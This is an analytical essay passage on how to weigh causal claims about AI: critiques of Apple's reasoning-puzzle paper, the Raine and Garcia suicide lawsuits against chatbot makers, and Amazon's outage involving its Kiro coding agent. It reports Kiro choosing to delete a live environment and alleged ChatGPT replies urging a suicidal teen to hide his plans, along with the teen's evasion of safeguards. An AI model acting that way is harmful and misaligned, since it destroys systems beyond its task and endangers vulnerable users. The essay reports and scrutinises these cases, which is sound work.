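In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They explained that these need a boat that holds four, which changes the puzzle's structure and makes it less suitable for testing planning. This explanation only indirectly acknowledges that the dropped puzzles had no solution. They made a stronger point in replying that most models had already failed at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved.

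They also dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, and answered the output-limit argument by looking at where the models first went wrong. With ten disks, the first wrong move usually came within roughly the first 100 of 1,023 moves. A model that had only hit its output limit would have made correct moves until its answer was cut off. The position of the first error is much better evidence than the final score, because the two explanations predict different positions.

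Another criticism was that a long answer is likely to include an unlucky random choice of word. The researchers re-ran R1 with that randomness switched off. It still collapsed, and at Tower of Hanoi it failed slightly earlier, at eight disks instead of nine.

The revision also softened the wording, changing the description of accuracy as eventually "collapsing to zero" to "near-zero". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Did Apple researchers overstate “The Illusion of Thinking” in reasoning models* (2025) quotes the earlier wording from the June version.

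### What remained after others repaired the test

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They used only solvable versions of River Crossing. The model reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat that held four people, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat that held three.

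The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds because the puzzle takes almost no planning when the boat holds four. Two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, repeatedly, for 197 crossings, without anyone being separated from their agent. With five pairs and a boat for three, there are very few ways to succeed. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, which weakens any claim about a general limit based on it.

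Gemini also had little trouble with two-person boats, which can carry at most three pairs across. Apple's three-pair puzzle was always solvable, so repairing the test cannot explain why Gemini did well where the models Apple tested had failed. Gemini was probably better at the puzzle. To separate the effect of the repair from the effect of the model, someone would have to run the same model on both versions of the test.

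For Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still failed consistently at around eight disks. So the output limit cannot be the whole explanation for the failures at that size, at least for Gemini. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse. They began to struggle at four disks and often moved the same disks back and forth without breaking a rule. However, the researchers ran only ten attempts at each size.

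Splitting the answer up doesn't remove another possible cause. A single bad move anywhere still ruins the solution, so a model that makes rare small mistakes will fail more often as the number of moves grows. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a version of this explanation. They suggest that each piece of text adds a little error to the model's internal calculation, and that the model writes something wrong when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, a rate of noise, and q, roughly the number of wrong directions in which the calculation can drift. If q is 2, it simplifies to

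accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. Suppose r is such that a model solves 90% of seven-disk puzzles. Taking c as the number of moves, the formula gives almost 100% at six disks, 44% at eight, 13% at nine and under 4% at ten. If each move instead carried the same independent risk of error, accuracy at ten disks would still be about 43%. A graph of the first set of figures would look like a sudden collapse, although nothing about the model changes between six disks and ten.

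Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight kinds of task, including Tower of Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in many cases but failed completely in one. It also doesn't explain why models write less working on the hardest puzzles, a pattern Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also saw. The scores alone can't show whether the models were sensibly declining to write out thousands of moves, as Chan thought, or had reached a limit on their ability to think, as Apple's researchers concluded.

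### Apple's motive and everyone else's

Some critics attacked Apple's reasons for publishing. The paper came out days before the company's annual developer conference. Apple had by then postponed a promised upgrade to Siri, and many people thought it was behind in AI. The analyst David Nicholson said in TechTarget's *Apple AI paper likely self-serving but has some merit* that the motivation for the discussion was "purely in Apple's interest", though he also saw some merit in it.

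Apple stood to gain if its rivals' models looked weak, which was a good reason to check its choice of puzzles. But rejecting the results on that ground would have been the fallacy of judging a claim by its source, and it would not have revealed that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs were unsolvable because the boat was too small. Critics found that flaw by examining the test. Failures on those puzzles no longer counted as evidence about reasoning, and neither did failures on Tower of Hanoi puzzles too long to write out. The failures on Tower of Hanoi with eight disks and river crossing with three pairs still needed an explanation, whatever Apple's motives were.

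Some people who offered less damning explanations also had interests. The reply's AI co-author was made by the company behind one of the tested models, although Lawsen describes the reply as his own joke. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models in his study. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested a Google model with some funding from Google's charity, which they say had no role in the work. On the other side, Marcus presented Apple's results as support for arguments he had been making since 1998.

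Most of these interests matter less than usual because other people can repeat the work. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reused Apple's instructions almost unchanged and published their own code, and Raju and Netrapalli published their data. But Apple did not publish exact success rates, so Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had to estimate them from its graphs. Access to the models also matters. Apple ran R1 on its own computers, which let it control the randomness precisely, but it could use Claude only through Anthropic's service.

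### Newer models

The makers of the models tested in 2025 have since built better ones. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had been working on for several weeks, according to a statement by Knuth quoted in Willison (2026). That would be hard to explain if reasoning models faced a fundamental barrier at the level of an eight-disk puzzle.

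Models still have trouble with long calculations when they can't use tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Opus on unfamiliar tasks that require a long chain of exact steps. At 127 steps, the number of moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks, each model got 3 out of 100 right. When the models could write and run code, they got 44 out of 50 right on the long tasks, even with incomplete runs counted as failures. The results suggest that newer models can get around this weakness with a tool that most of them now have, although the tasks were not Apple's puzzles.

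Output limits still complicate test scores. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a test of scientific discovery that includes puzzles such as finding a counterfeit coin, reports that GPT-6.1 Sol solved 71 of its 84 hardest problems, while a model called Flash solved 32. Sol ran at a high effort setting, while Flash was limited to 16,384 tokens per call and hit that limit in 27% of its decisions. The paper therefore warns that its counts of the ways Flash failed do not separate bad reasoning from answers that were cut short.

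## Lawsuits that blame chatbots for suicides

Outsiders could check Apple's explanation by rerunning its puzzles. When a family says a chatbot caused a suicide, researchers can rerun the model's side of the conversation, but not the person's.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had used Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. The judge let most of her claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms. The settlement is weak evidence about what caused Setzer's death, because a company may pay to avoid a trial over a child's death even if it expects to win.

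In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 over their son Adam, who died that April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026) put the case and 11 others before one judge, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The group had grown to 33 lawsuits by December 1, 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). There appears to be no public report of a trial or of a ruling on what caused Adam's death.

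### What each side says caused the death

The Raines blame both the design of ChatGPT and what it wrote to Adam. In *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), they call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". The choices they list are a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, a tendency to affirm whatever the user felt, constant prompts to keep talking, and availability at any hour. They also allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods, offered to draft a note, and drew him away from his family.

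OpenAI's answer, filed in November 2025, denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that Adam told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The answer also points to a medication, to information he found elsewhere, and to his "misuse" of the product. Often the two sides describe the same events differently:

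| Event or circumstance | The Raines' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT referred Adam to sources of help | The referrals were perfunctory, and harmful answers continued | It did so more than 100 times |
| Adam got past safeguards by giving false reasons for his questions | ChatGPT had suggested this | He broke the terms of use |
| Adam had suicidal thoughts | ChatGPT affirmed and deepened them | They began years earlier |
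| Nobody stepped in | ChatGPT urged him to hide his plans from his family | He said he had reached out to people repeatedly |

The last point in OpenAI's account comes from MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). That point depends on what Adam told ChatGPT, and the people he was referring to may remember it differently.

Most of these accounts of what caused Adam's death can be true at the same time. His earlier suicidal thoughts and ChatGPT's replies could both have been necessary for it. "Misuse", like "user error", is mainly a claim about blame.

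Garcia similarly blamed humanlike characters and missing safeguards. Character.AI's early defence was mostly legal and included an argument that the US Constitution protects chatbot output as speech. The parties settled before any jury had weighed the evidence about what caused the suicide.

### Can such conversations raise the risk of suicide?

General causation is plausible because other people's words can affect suicide rates. In 2020 Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled studies of media reports on celebrity suicides and found that suicides rose by about 13% over the next month or two (95% interval 8% to 18%). Other research suggests that stories about people who get through a crisis can reduce suicidal thoughts, so a chatbot could plausibly do harm or good.

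The evidence on chatbots themselves is less direct. In 2025 RAND researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had rated by risk, 100 times each. The chatbots generally avoided answering the riskiest questions directly but were inconsistent on less extreme ones (Fortune, 2025). The study measured replies to single questions, not their effects on people. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. That admission was against its interest, and it is more relevant to Adam's months of use than the RAND study is.

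Trials on people have measured outcomes milder than suicide. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth gave 106 adults a chatbot built for therapy and put 104 on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell more in the chatbot group, but the trial excluded people who were actively suicidal, and staff monitored the conversations. In another 2025 trial, researchers from MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to different kinds of ChatGPT use for four weeks. Heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but people chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use.

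Neither trial could have detected an effect on deaths. At the world average suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 people a year, a study would need to follow nearly 5 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase. Few organizations besides the chatbot companies could run a comparison that large.

A survey of about 21,000 American adults, published in 2026, found that daily users of generative AI had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. This doesn't show that AI use causes depression, because depression may make people use AI more, or something else may cause both. Danish psychiatrists searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, mostly by worsening delusions. The search could find only cases that staff had written down, and it had no comparison group.

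I think some chatbot conversations can probably contribute to a suicide, mainly because what people say can, and because chatbots sometimes give replies that clinicians consider dangerous. But no published study appears to measure how often this happens, or whether chatbots prevent more suicides than they cause.

### What OpenAI's user counts can't show

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI then reported 800 million weekly users, so that share was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts weekly users at over 900 million, which would mean about 1.35 million people if the share had not changed.

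A critic can't use this figure to show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal, because people who are already in distress may turn to a chatbot. OpenAI can't use the small percentage to show that its product is safe either, because the replies could still make some of those people worse. The count also depends on what OpenAI's software classifies as a sign of intent.

Counts of deaths have the same limitation. Among 900 million ChatGPT users, about 1,500 would die by suicide each week at the world average rate, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar calculation in a 2025 interview and got about the same number. Some of those people would have discussed suicide with ChatGPT shortly before they died, and their families would find the conversations. To find out whether ChatGPT had an effect, researchers would have to compare these users with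 similar people who had different conversations or none.

### From group data to one person

Even if researchers did measure such an effect, a court would still have to decide whether the conversations made the difference for Adam. For illnesses that can have many causes, American courts often ask whether exposure more than doubles the risk, because it is then more likely than not that an exposed person who became ill would not have done so without the exposure. The Texas Supreme Court adopted a version of this rule in 1997. Other courts treat a doubled risk as sufficient proof but not as essential. In 2002 a federal appeals court refused to require it of people exposed to radiation from the Hanford nuclear site.

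Applied strictly, the rule can defeat every claim when the effect is real but modest. If chatbots raised suicides by 13%, as the celebrity reports did, there would be 113 deaths for every 100 expected. At least 13 of those 113 families would have lost someone because of a chatbot, but from the group data alone, each could show only about a 12% probability that a chatbot caused the death.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued since the late 1980s that such figures can understate causation. Suppose that within ten years, 100 people in a group would die by suicide without chatbots and 120 would with chatbots. The excess is 20 of the 120 deaths, or 17%. If the chatbots also brought forward 50 of the other 100 deaths, some by years, they caused 70 of the 120 deaths to happen when they did, or 58%, but the ten-year totals would be the same.

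This objection is especially relevant to suicide because a crisis can pass. About nine in ten people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. Even if a person would have died eight years later without the conversation, they would have had those eight years to get help.

Chatbots may also prevent some suicides and cause others. If they saved 30 of the 100 people who would have died without chatbots but led 30 others to their deaths, the total would still be 100 and the relative risk would be 1. Chatbots would nevertheless have caused 30% of the deaths. So even if a company proved that its chatbot had no overall effect on suicides, the chatbot could still have caused a particular one.

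Greenland and Robins showed that group data usually cannot determine the true probability in a given case, so the evidence about the individual matters more. Their argument doesn't prove that the probability is high in any given case.

### What Adam's history can and can't settle

OpenAI's evidence of Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts is relevant, but such thoughts are common and rarely lead to death. In a 2023 government survey, about 20% of American high-school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. Roughly 10 in 100,000 people of that age die by suicide each year, or about one for every 2,000 who consider it. Adam's earlier thoughts therefore can't show that he would have died without ChatGPT, though he might have, because of other things in his life.

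His history might also have made him more susceptible. If a harmful conversation adds the same small risk for everyone, it is less likely to have been decisive for someone already at high risk. But it might instead multiply a person's existing risk, in which case it is just as likely to have been decisive for him as for someone at low risk, and it does the most damage to vulnerable people. Nobody has the data to tell which is closer to the truth.

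An amended complaint adds that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to about 300 in April, while the share with self-harm content rose from 1.6% to 17%. This pattern fits the Raines' account, in which ChatGPT drew him in, but it also fits one in which he used ChatGPT more because his condition had worsened for other reasons. Without evidence of whether his decline or his heavier use came first, the pattern is about equally likely under both accounts.

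Dates can at least rule out some explanations. On April 25, 2025, two weeks after Adam died, OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o notably more flattering. That update can't have contributed to his death, although earlier versions of GPT-4o may have been flattering too, to a lesser degree.

The alleged exchange about hiding Adam's plans is more informative than the totals. According to the Raines, Adam wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of what he was planning and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden. If he was about to let his family find out and changed his mind because of that reply, a different reply might have saved him. To judge this, a court would need the messages before and after the exchange, and evidence of what he did next.

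### Who should answer for it

Even proving what caused a death doesn't establish legal responsibility for it. Arshad (2025) reports in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* that the Raines' lawyers said they would prove OpenAI rushed its chatbot to market. A rushed launch might show carelessness, but it would show what caused Adam's death only if slower testing would have changed the replies he received.

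The parties also dispute whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, while the maker of a defective product can be liable without having been careless. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that the judge in Garcia accepted that Character.AI could be a product, at least for claims about the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. Plaintiffs therefore have a reason to blame design features even when a particular message seems the more direct cause.

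California's highest court ruled in 1988 that a church had no legal duty to prevent the death of a suicidal man its pastors had counselled, because the pastors were not therapists. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot should not have a greater duty than a pastor. The Raines could reply that they are suing over harm ChatGPT did, not just its failure to prevent a death. California juries decide whether a defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The conduct doesn't have to be the only cause, but it usually doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it.

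### Quoting from thousands of chats

OpenAI complained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the Raines had quoted "selective portions" of the chats. It filed the transcripts under seal, so outsiders could not check the claim in its court filing that a "full reading" showed ChatGPT had not caused the death. Three weeks later, OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

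The complaint is selective, as complaints are. A lawyer could pick 20 alarming messages out of thousands even if nearly all the rest were harmless. OpenAI's total of more than 100 referrals to help is selective too, and the Raines cite their own total of 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, about six times as many as Adam made. A reply that gave the number of a suicide hotline (988 in the United States) could count towards both totals. Neither total shows whether ChatGPT offered help at the right moments, or what the rest of each message encouraged Adam to do.

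How much of the conversation to quote depends on the claim. One dangerous reply is enough to refute the claim that the safeguards always worked. To show that ChatGPT usually encouraged Adam, or usually tried to protect him, someone would have to classify all the messages, or a random sample, preferably without knowing which side was paying. Even a perfect classification would describe only the conversation, and not his family, his school, his medical care or whatever he didn't type.

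The Garcia case raised the more basic question of who wrote the chatbot's replies. Character.AI let users edit them, and the company said Sewell had edited some to make them sexually explicit. The company could check this in its records, but someone reading a screenshot could not. Garcia's complaint quoted a reply that seemed to dismiss his reason for hesitating, while newspaper excerpts from his chats also included replies telling him not to hurt himself.

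### Campaign groups and the lawyers they work with

Many of these cases have backing from organizations that want to change how AI companies behave. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes Tech Justice Law, which helped bring the Raine case, as a "litigation and advocacy organization". The Center for Humane Technology, which advised on the Garcia suit, calls litigation "a powerful tool in tech regulatory efforts" in its *Litigation Case Study*. These groups gain influence if people blame chatbot design, and a finding that illness was the main cause would help them less. Plaintiffs' law firms also have a financial interest because they usually take a share of any award.

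Jim Steyer, who heads the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, reacted to Adam's death by saying the tech industry's methods had "a body count". The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported this the same week, while California lawmakers were considering a bill on companion chatbots. In January 2026 his group joined OpenAI in backing a ballot measure on children and AI, so a group's interests don't always set it against AI companies.

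Causal claims by the plaintiffs' lawyers need the same checks as a company's. In November 2025, Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center asked for the California cases to be coordinated. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, calls their memorandum "a partisan presentation". The memorandum states that ChatGPT and similar chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". Its next sentence calls humanlike design foreseeably harmful and cites a pilot study of chatbots meant to reduce psychological burden in young cancer patients. Nearby citations include a 2023 study of chatbots' potential for emotional support and a 2021 review of brain scans in schizophrenia. Studies like these can't establish that ChatGPT causes psychosis, whether or not it does.

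Readers also should not treat an allegation as independently confirmed because several lawsuits repeat it. The memorandum lists the same five design features as the Raine complaint, in the same words. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the states' complaints, which came from the same counsel. The chat logs of different users are separate evidence, but lawyers choose which cases to file, so the logs that reach court are probably worse than a typical suicidal user's.

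Without these groups, though, much of this evidence might never have become public. Few grieving parents could afford to sue a large AI company alone, and the company has reasons to stay silent. OpenAI's request that people "reserve judgment" until the facts emerge in court is sensible, but it also serves the company's interests as a defendant.

### Evidence that would change a fair reader's mind

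OpenAI could supply the best evidence on general causation. When a company introduces a new safeguard, it can give it to a random half of users first and compare suicide attempts and deaths in the two groups. Linking the groups to medical and death records would raise serious privacy problems, but an independent body could do it without giving the company the records. If attempts and deaths were less common among people with the safeguard, that would support the families' claim that a chatbot's replies affect suicide risk. A precise estimate of little or no difference would count against the claim for that safeguard, though it would not rule out harm to some users and benefit to others.

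In Adam's case, the Raines' explanation becomes more likely if the full record shows that his plans became firmer after particular replies, or that he was ready to tell someone until ChatGPT discouraged him. OpenAI's explanation becomes more likely if doctors' notes, messages to friends or searches elsewhere show that he had already settled on a plan and that the chats didn't change it. Records made before anyone expected a lawsuit deserve more weight than what either side's witnesses remember now.

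Re-running the conversations could show how often GPT-4o gives replies like the ones Adam received, but not what he would have done if he had received a different reply. Only OpenAI can restore the model, memory and settings that ChatGPT had in the spring of 2025. An outside investigator with access to that setup could resample the worst replies hundreds of times. If GPT-4o gave similar replies in half of the runs, the Raines' claim of a design defect would be much stronger than if it did so once in 500.

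## Amazon's explanation of an outage involving its coding agent

Amazon blamed a user for an outage in December 2025 that involved its coding agent, Kiro. OpenAI also blamed a user when it described Adam Raine's "misuse" of ChatGPT, but Raine was outside the company, while the user Amazon blamed was one of its own engineers. Amazon made the agent, ran the system that failed and employed the engineer, so it held the records. Outsiders know about the outage mainly because employees talked to a newspaper.

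### Two accounts of the December outage

On February 20, 2026, the Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption to a system run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, they said engineers had let the coding agent, Kiro, make some changes, and it had decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. A senior employee described two outages involving AI tools as "small but entirely foreseeable".

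Amazon replied on its website the same day. It attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Only one service had failed, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, and no customer had asked about it. Amazon wrote that the same problem "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". GeekWire quotes a shorter version, "user error, not AI error", which had already appeared in the Financial Times.

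The two accounts agree on more than Amazon's tone suggests. In its post, Amazon does not dispute that Kiro chose to delete the environment or that the outage lasted 13 hours, though it calls the event "brief". It also says the outage affected one of 39 regions worldwide, while a statement to The Decoder describes the same region as one of two in mainland China. Both descriptions can be accurate, but neither helps identify the cause.

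Amazon called the claim that the second outage had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Someone who read only the blog post could easily have concluded that there was no second event.

### The "any developer tool" defence

The disagreement is about what caused this outage, and, as Gizmodo pointed out, an AI agent made the error. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but that is a point about general causation, meaning what can cause such an outage. It doesn't rule out the agent as the cause of this one.

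On the reported facts, the outage required both the excess permissions and Kiro's use of them to delete the environment. Kiro could not have deleted it with narrower permissions, and the excess permissions would have caused no harm that day if Kiro had repaired the environment in place or stopped to ask. The evidence of misconfigured access controls therefore supports the first half of Amazon's explanation but not the words "not AI".

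Amazon could defend the narrower claim that permissions were the right thing to fix. Nobody can guarantee what an agent will choose to do or what a tired engineer will type, so a careful company limits the damage either can cause. This is a good argument about prevention, and perhaps about blame, but making it means accepting that the agent made a bad choice.

It is also unclear which user made the error. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role "with broader permissions than expected", and called this "not an AI autonomy issue". If the engineer did not know about the extra permissions, whoever set up the role may have made the mistake. The spokesperson added that Kiro requests authorization by default before it acts. If so, the engineer may have approved the deletion, someone may have switched the requests off, or the requests may have failed to appear. Amazon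 has not said publicly which of these happened. An engineer who read a clear warning and approved the deletion would be much more responsible than one who never saw a request.

Amazon's own engineers recommend asking such questions. AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* describes how staff analyse incidents by repeatedly asking why each cause arose. If the answer is human error, they should "always ask why the human error was possible". AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* lists it as bad practice to identify only human error without adding training or automation to prevent it. Amazon did add safeguards, so it seems to have followed this advice internally, but its public explanation doesn't trace the causes as far back as its engineers are supposed to.

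A user's account of a similar accident was more complete. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a website's live database while using Anthropic's Claude Code. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified what was safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He blamed himself for relying too much on the agent and letting it carry out the changes from start to finish, but he didn't claim that the agent had nothing to do with the loss.

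### What rates would settle the matter

Amazon told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them, but it published no figures. Nolan also reports an analysis by the code-review company CodeRabbit, which found that in 470 proposed changes to open-source software, code written by AI had about 1.7 times as many issues as code written by people. But CodeRabbit sells a remedy for bad code, and flaws in code are different from an agent's decision to delete a live system.

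A better comparison would give people and agents the same jobs with the same permissions. Suppose Amazon assigned repair jobs at random and counted how often each group deleted a live environment. These figures, per 100,000 jobs, are invented:

| Who does the job | Narrow permissions | Broad permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 0 | 2 |
| Agents | 0 | 10 |

Narrower permissions would prevent all 10 of the agents' deletions. Giving the jobs to engineers would prevent at least 8 of the 10, so under the assumptions described earlier, the probability of necessity for using an agent would be at least 80%. These shares add up to more than 100% because most of the deletions needed both broad permissions and an agent. Results like these would make "coincidence" a poor description of the agent's role.

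Suppose engineers with broad permissions also made 10 deletions per 100,000 jobs. Amazon could then fairly say that its agent was no more dangerous than a person. But the figures would not show what a person would have done in December. A few jobs might be so badly set up that anyone would delete the environment, in which case an engineer would have caused the same outage. It's also possible that people and agents make rare slips on different jobs. An engineer given Kiro's job would then almost certainly have left the environment alone.

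To tell these apart, Amazon could recreate the December job in a copy of the system, then give it to Kiro 50 times and to 50 engineers who had not heard about the outage. If Kiro deleted the environment in 30 runs and only 1 engineer did, the agent's involvement very probably made the difference. If 30 engineers also deleted it, Amazon's defence would be much stronger. The test would be hard to arrange because the engineers would have to believe the system was live, or at least behave as if it were.

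Equal error rates would not rule out AI as a reason for a rise in outages either. If agents let engineers make five times as many changes, and each change is as risky as before, the company should expect five times as many outages.

### The March document and the deleted reference

The next dispute concerned a possible rise in outages. In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that staff had prepared an internal document for a meeting about the incidents. The first version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone removed the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. The Decoder quotes another line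 from the briefing, about new uses of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

In a second post, Amazon said only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI", and said its systems had let a user error have a wider impact than it should have. It also said the Financial Times had already corrected some of its initial claims.

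"Unrelated" is hard to defend, because the engineer would presumably not have made that mistake if the tool had given correct advice. The outdated wiki and the weak limits on the damage were probably causes too, but they don't make the tool's advice any less of a cause.

Amazon's denial is also narrower than the deleted reference. It covers a few incidents over one week, while the reference described a pattern over several months. "AI-written code" is also narrower than "GenAI-assisted changes", which could include changes an engineer made on an AI tool's advice. So both the denial and the first version of the document could be accurate.

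People sometimes delete statements from drafts because they turn out to be wrong, so the deletion may be innocent even though it looks suspicious. Suppose the staff would have listed AI as a factor 60% of the time if it was one and 15% of the time if it wasn't. The first version then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the probability that AI was a factor from 50% to 80%. If editors remove 50% of true references and 80% of false ones, the deletion lowers that probability to 71%. If they remove 80% of the true ones, because those are embarrassing, and 50% of the false ones, the deletion raises it to 86%. These numbers are also invented, but under either assumption the original wording matters more than its removal. It would help to know who removed it and whether they had checked the incidents first. They may even have removed it for legal reasons, since lawyers sometimes advise companies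 to keep such findings out of writing.

### The employees' motives and Amazon's

The anonymous employees may have had interests of their own. Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, according to Roytburg, and its chief executive had said AI would let the company manage with fewer people. Employees who feared for their jobs had a reason to publicise failures of the tools that might replace them. Gizmodo reports that Amazon was steering its engineers towards Kiro although many preferred rival tools. The engineer's colleagues may simply have resented seeing a person blamed.

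Anonymous sources can exaggerate more easily because readers can't hold them to account. But employees who leak to a newspaper risk their jobs, and some may have spoken because they thought the public explanation was wrong.

The four sources may also share a single origin, like lawsuits that copy the same allegations. If all four knew about the outage only from the internal postmortem, readers would be relying on one document they couldn't see, though it might be excellent evidence.

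Amazon did not deny that Kiro decided to delete the environment, which is the strongest support for the employees' account. The company had the records, a strong motive to deny whatever it could, and two blog posts in which to do so, and it did contest the location of the second event. The employee's opinion that the outages were "entirely foreseeable" deserves less trust, because outages often look foreseeable afterwards.

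Amazon's interest is easier to see. GeekWire notes that it sells agents like Kiro to AWS customers, and that AWS earned $12.5 billion in operating income in a single quarter. Blaming its own engineer protected the product, though it didn't shift liability to an outside customer, as "user error" usually does. Admitting to badly configured access controls harmed Amazon, because AWS customers rely on it for security, but doubts about the agent's judgement could have harmed it more.

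In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Corey Quinn (2026) argues that the rebuttals are revealing because he can't recall AWS demanding a correction over an ordinary outage. Quinn advises companies on reducing their AWS bills and attracts part of his audience by mocking AWS. His observation suggests that Amazon cared more than usual about this story. But Amazon would have cared about it whether it was true or false, so the rebuttals are little help in determining what caused the outage.

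### What the new safeguards imply

After the December outage, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access, which means a second person checks before anyone changes a live system. The Decoder wrote that this "sits uneasily" with the claim of user error. The criticism is weak, because a second reviewer can catch mistakes by people as well as by agents. A company that believed the engineer was at fault would also have had good reason to add the check.

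American courts are cautious about such inferences partly because companies might otherwise be afraid to make repairs. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally stops a plaintiff from using later repairs to prove negligence or a defect.

The new rule supports one detail of the employees' account. If AWS had to make peer review mandatory, some people could previously change live systems without it. The rule also suggests that AWS thought the accident could happen again. The Stack notes that AWS did not specify whether the review applies to everyone or only to agents, or who counts as a peer. A rule only for agents would suggest that AWS considered them a particular risk.

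In March, The Decoder reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied any new approval requirement for engineers working with AI. The same month, NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers needed two reviews before changing any of 335 critical systems. If that rule covered all changes, with or without AI, Amazon's denial could be accurate even though approvals had become stricter.

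### Would the law have required a report?

The reporting duties in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were not in force in December 2025. These are the main AI incident laws that might otherwise have forced Amazon to give a fuller account, though a similar outage today would probably fall outside all three.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
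|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2, 2026, but the main high-risk rules start on December 2, 2027 or later | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who reports | Mainly providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Developers above the same computing threshold |
| Usual deadline | 15 days, or less for deaths and some other cases | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |

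Article 73 covers "serious" incidents. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in draft guidance, European Commission, 2025). A temporary loss of a spending tool in China is none of these. A general coding agent is also not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, although an agent that controlled the safety of a power grid might be.

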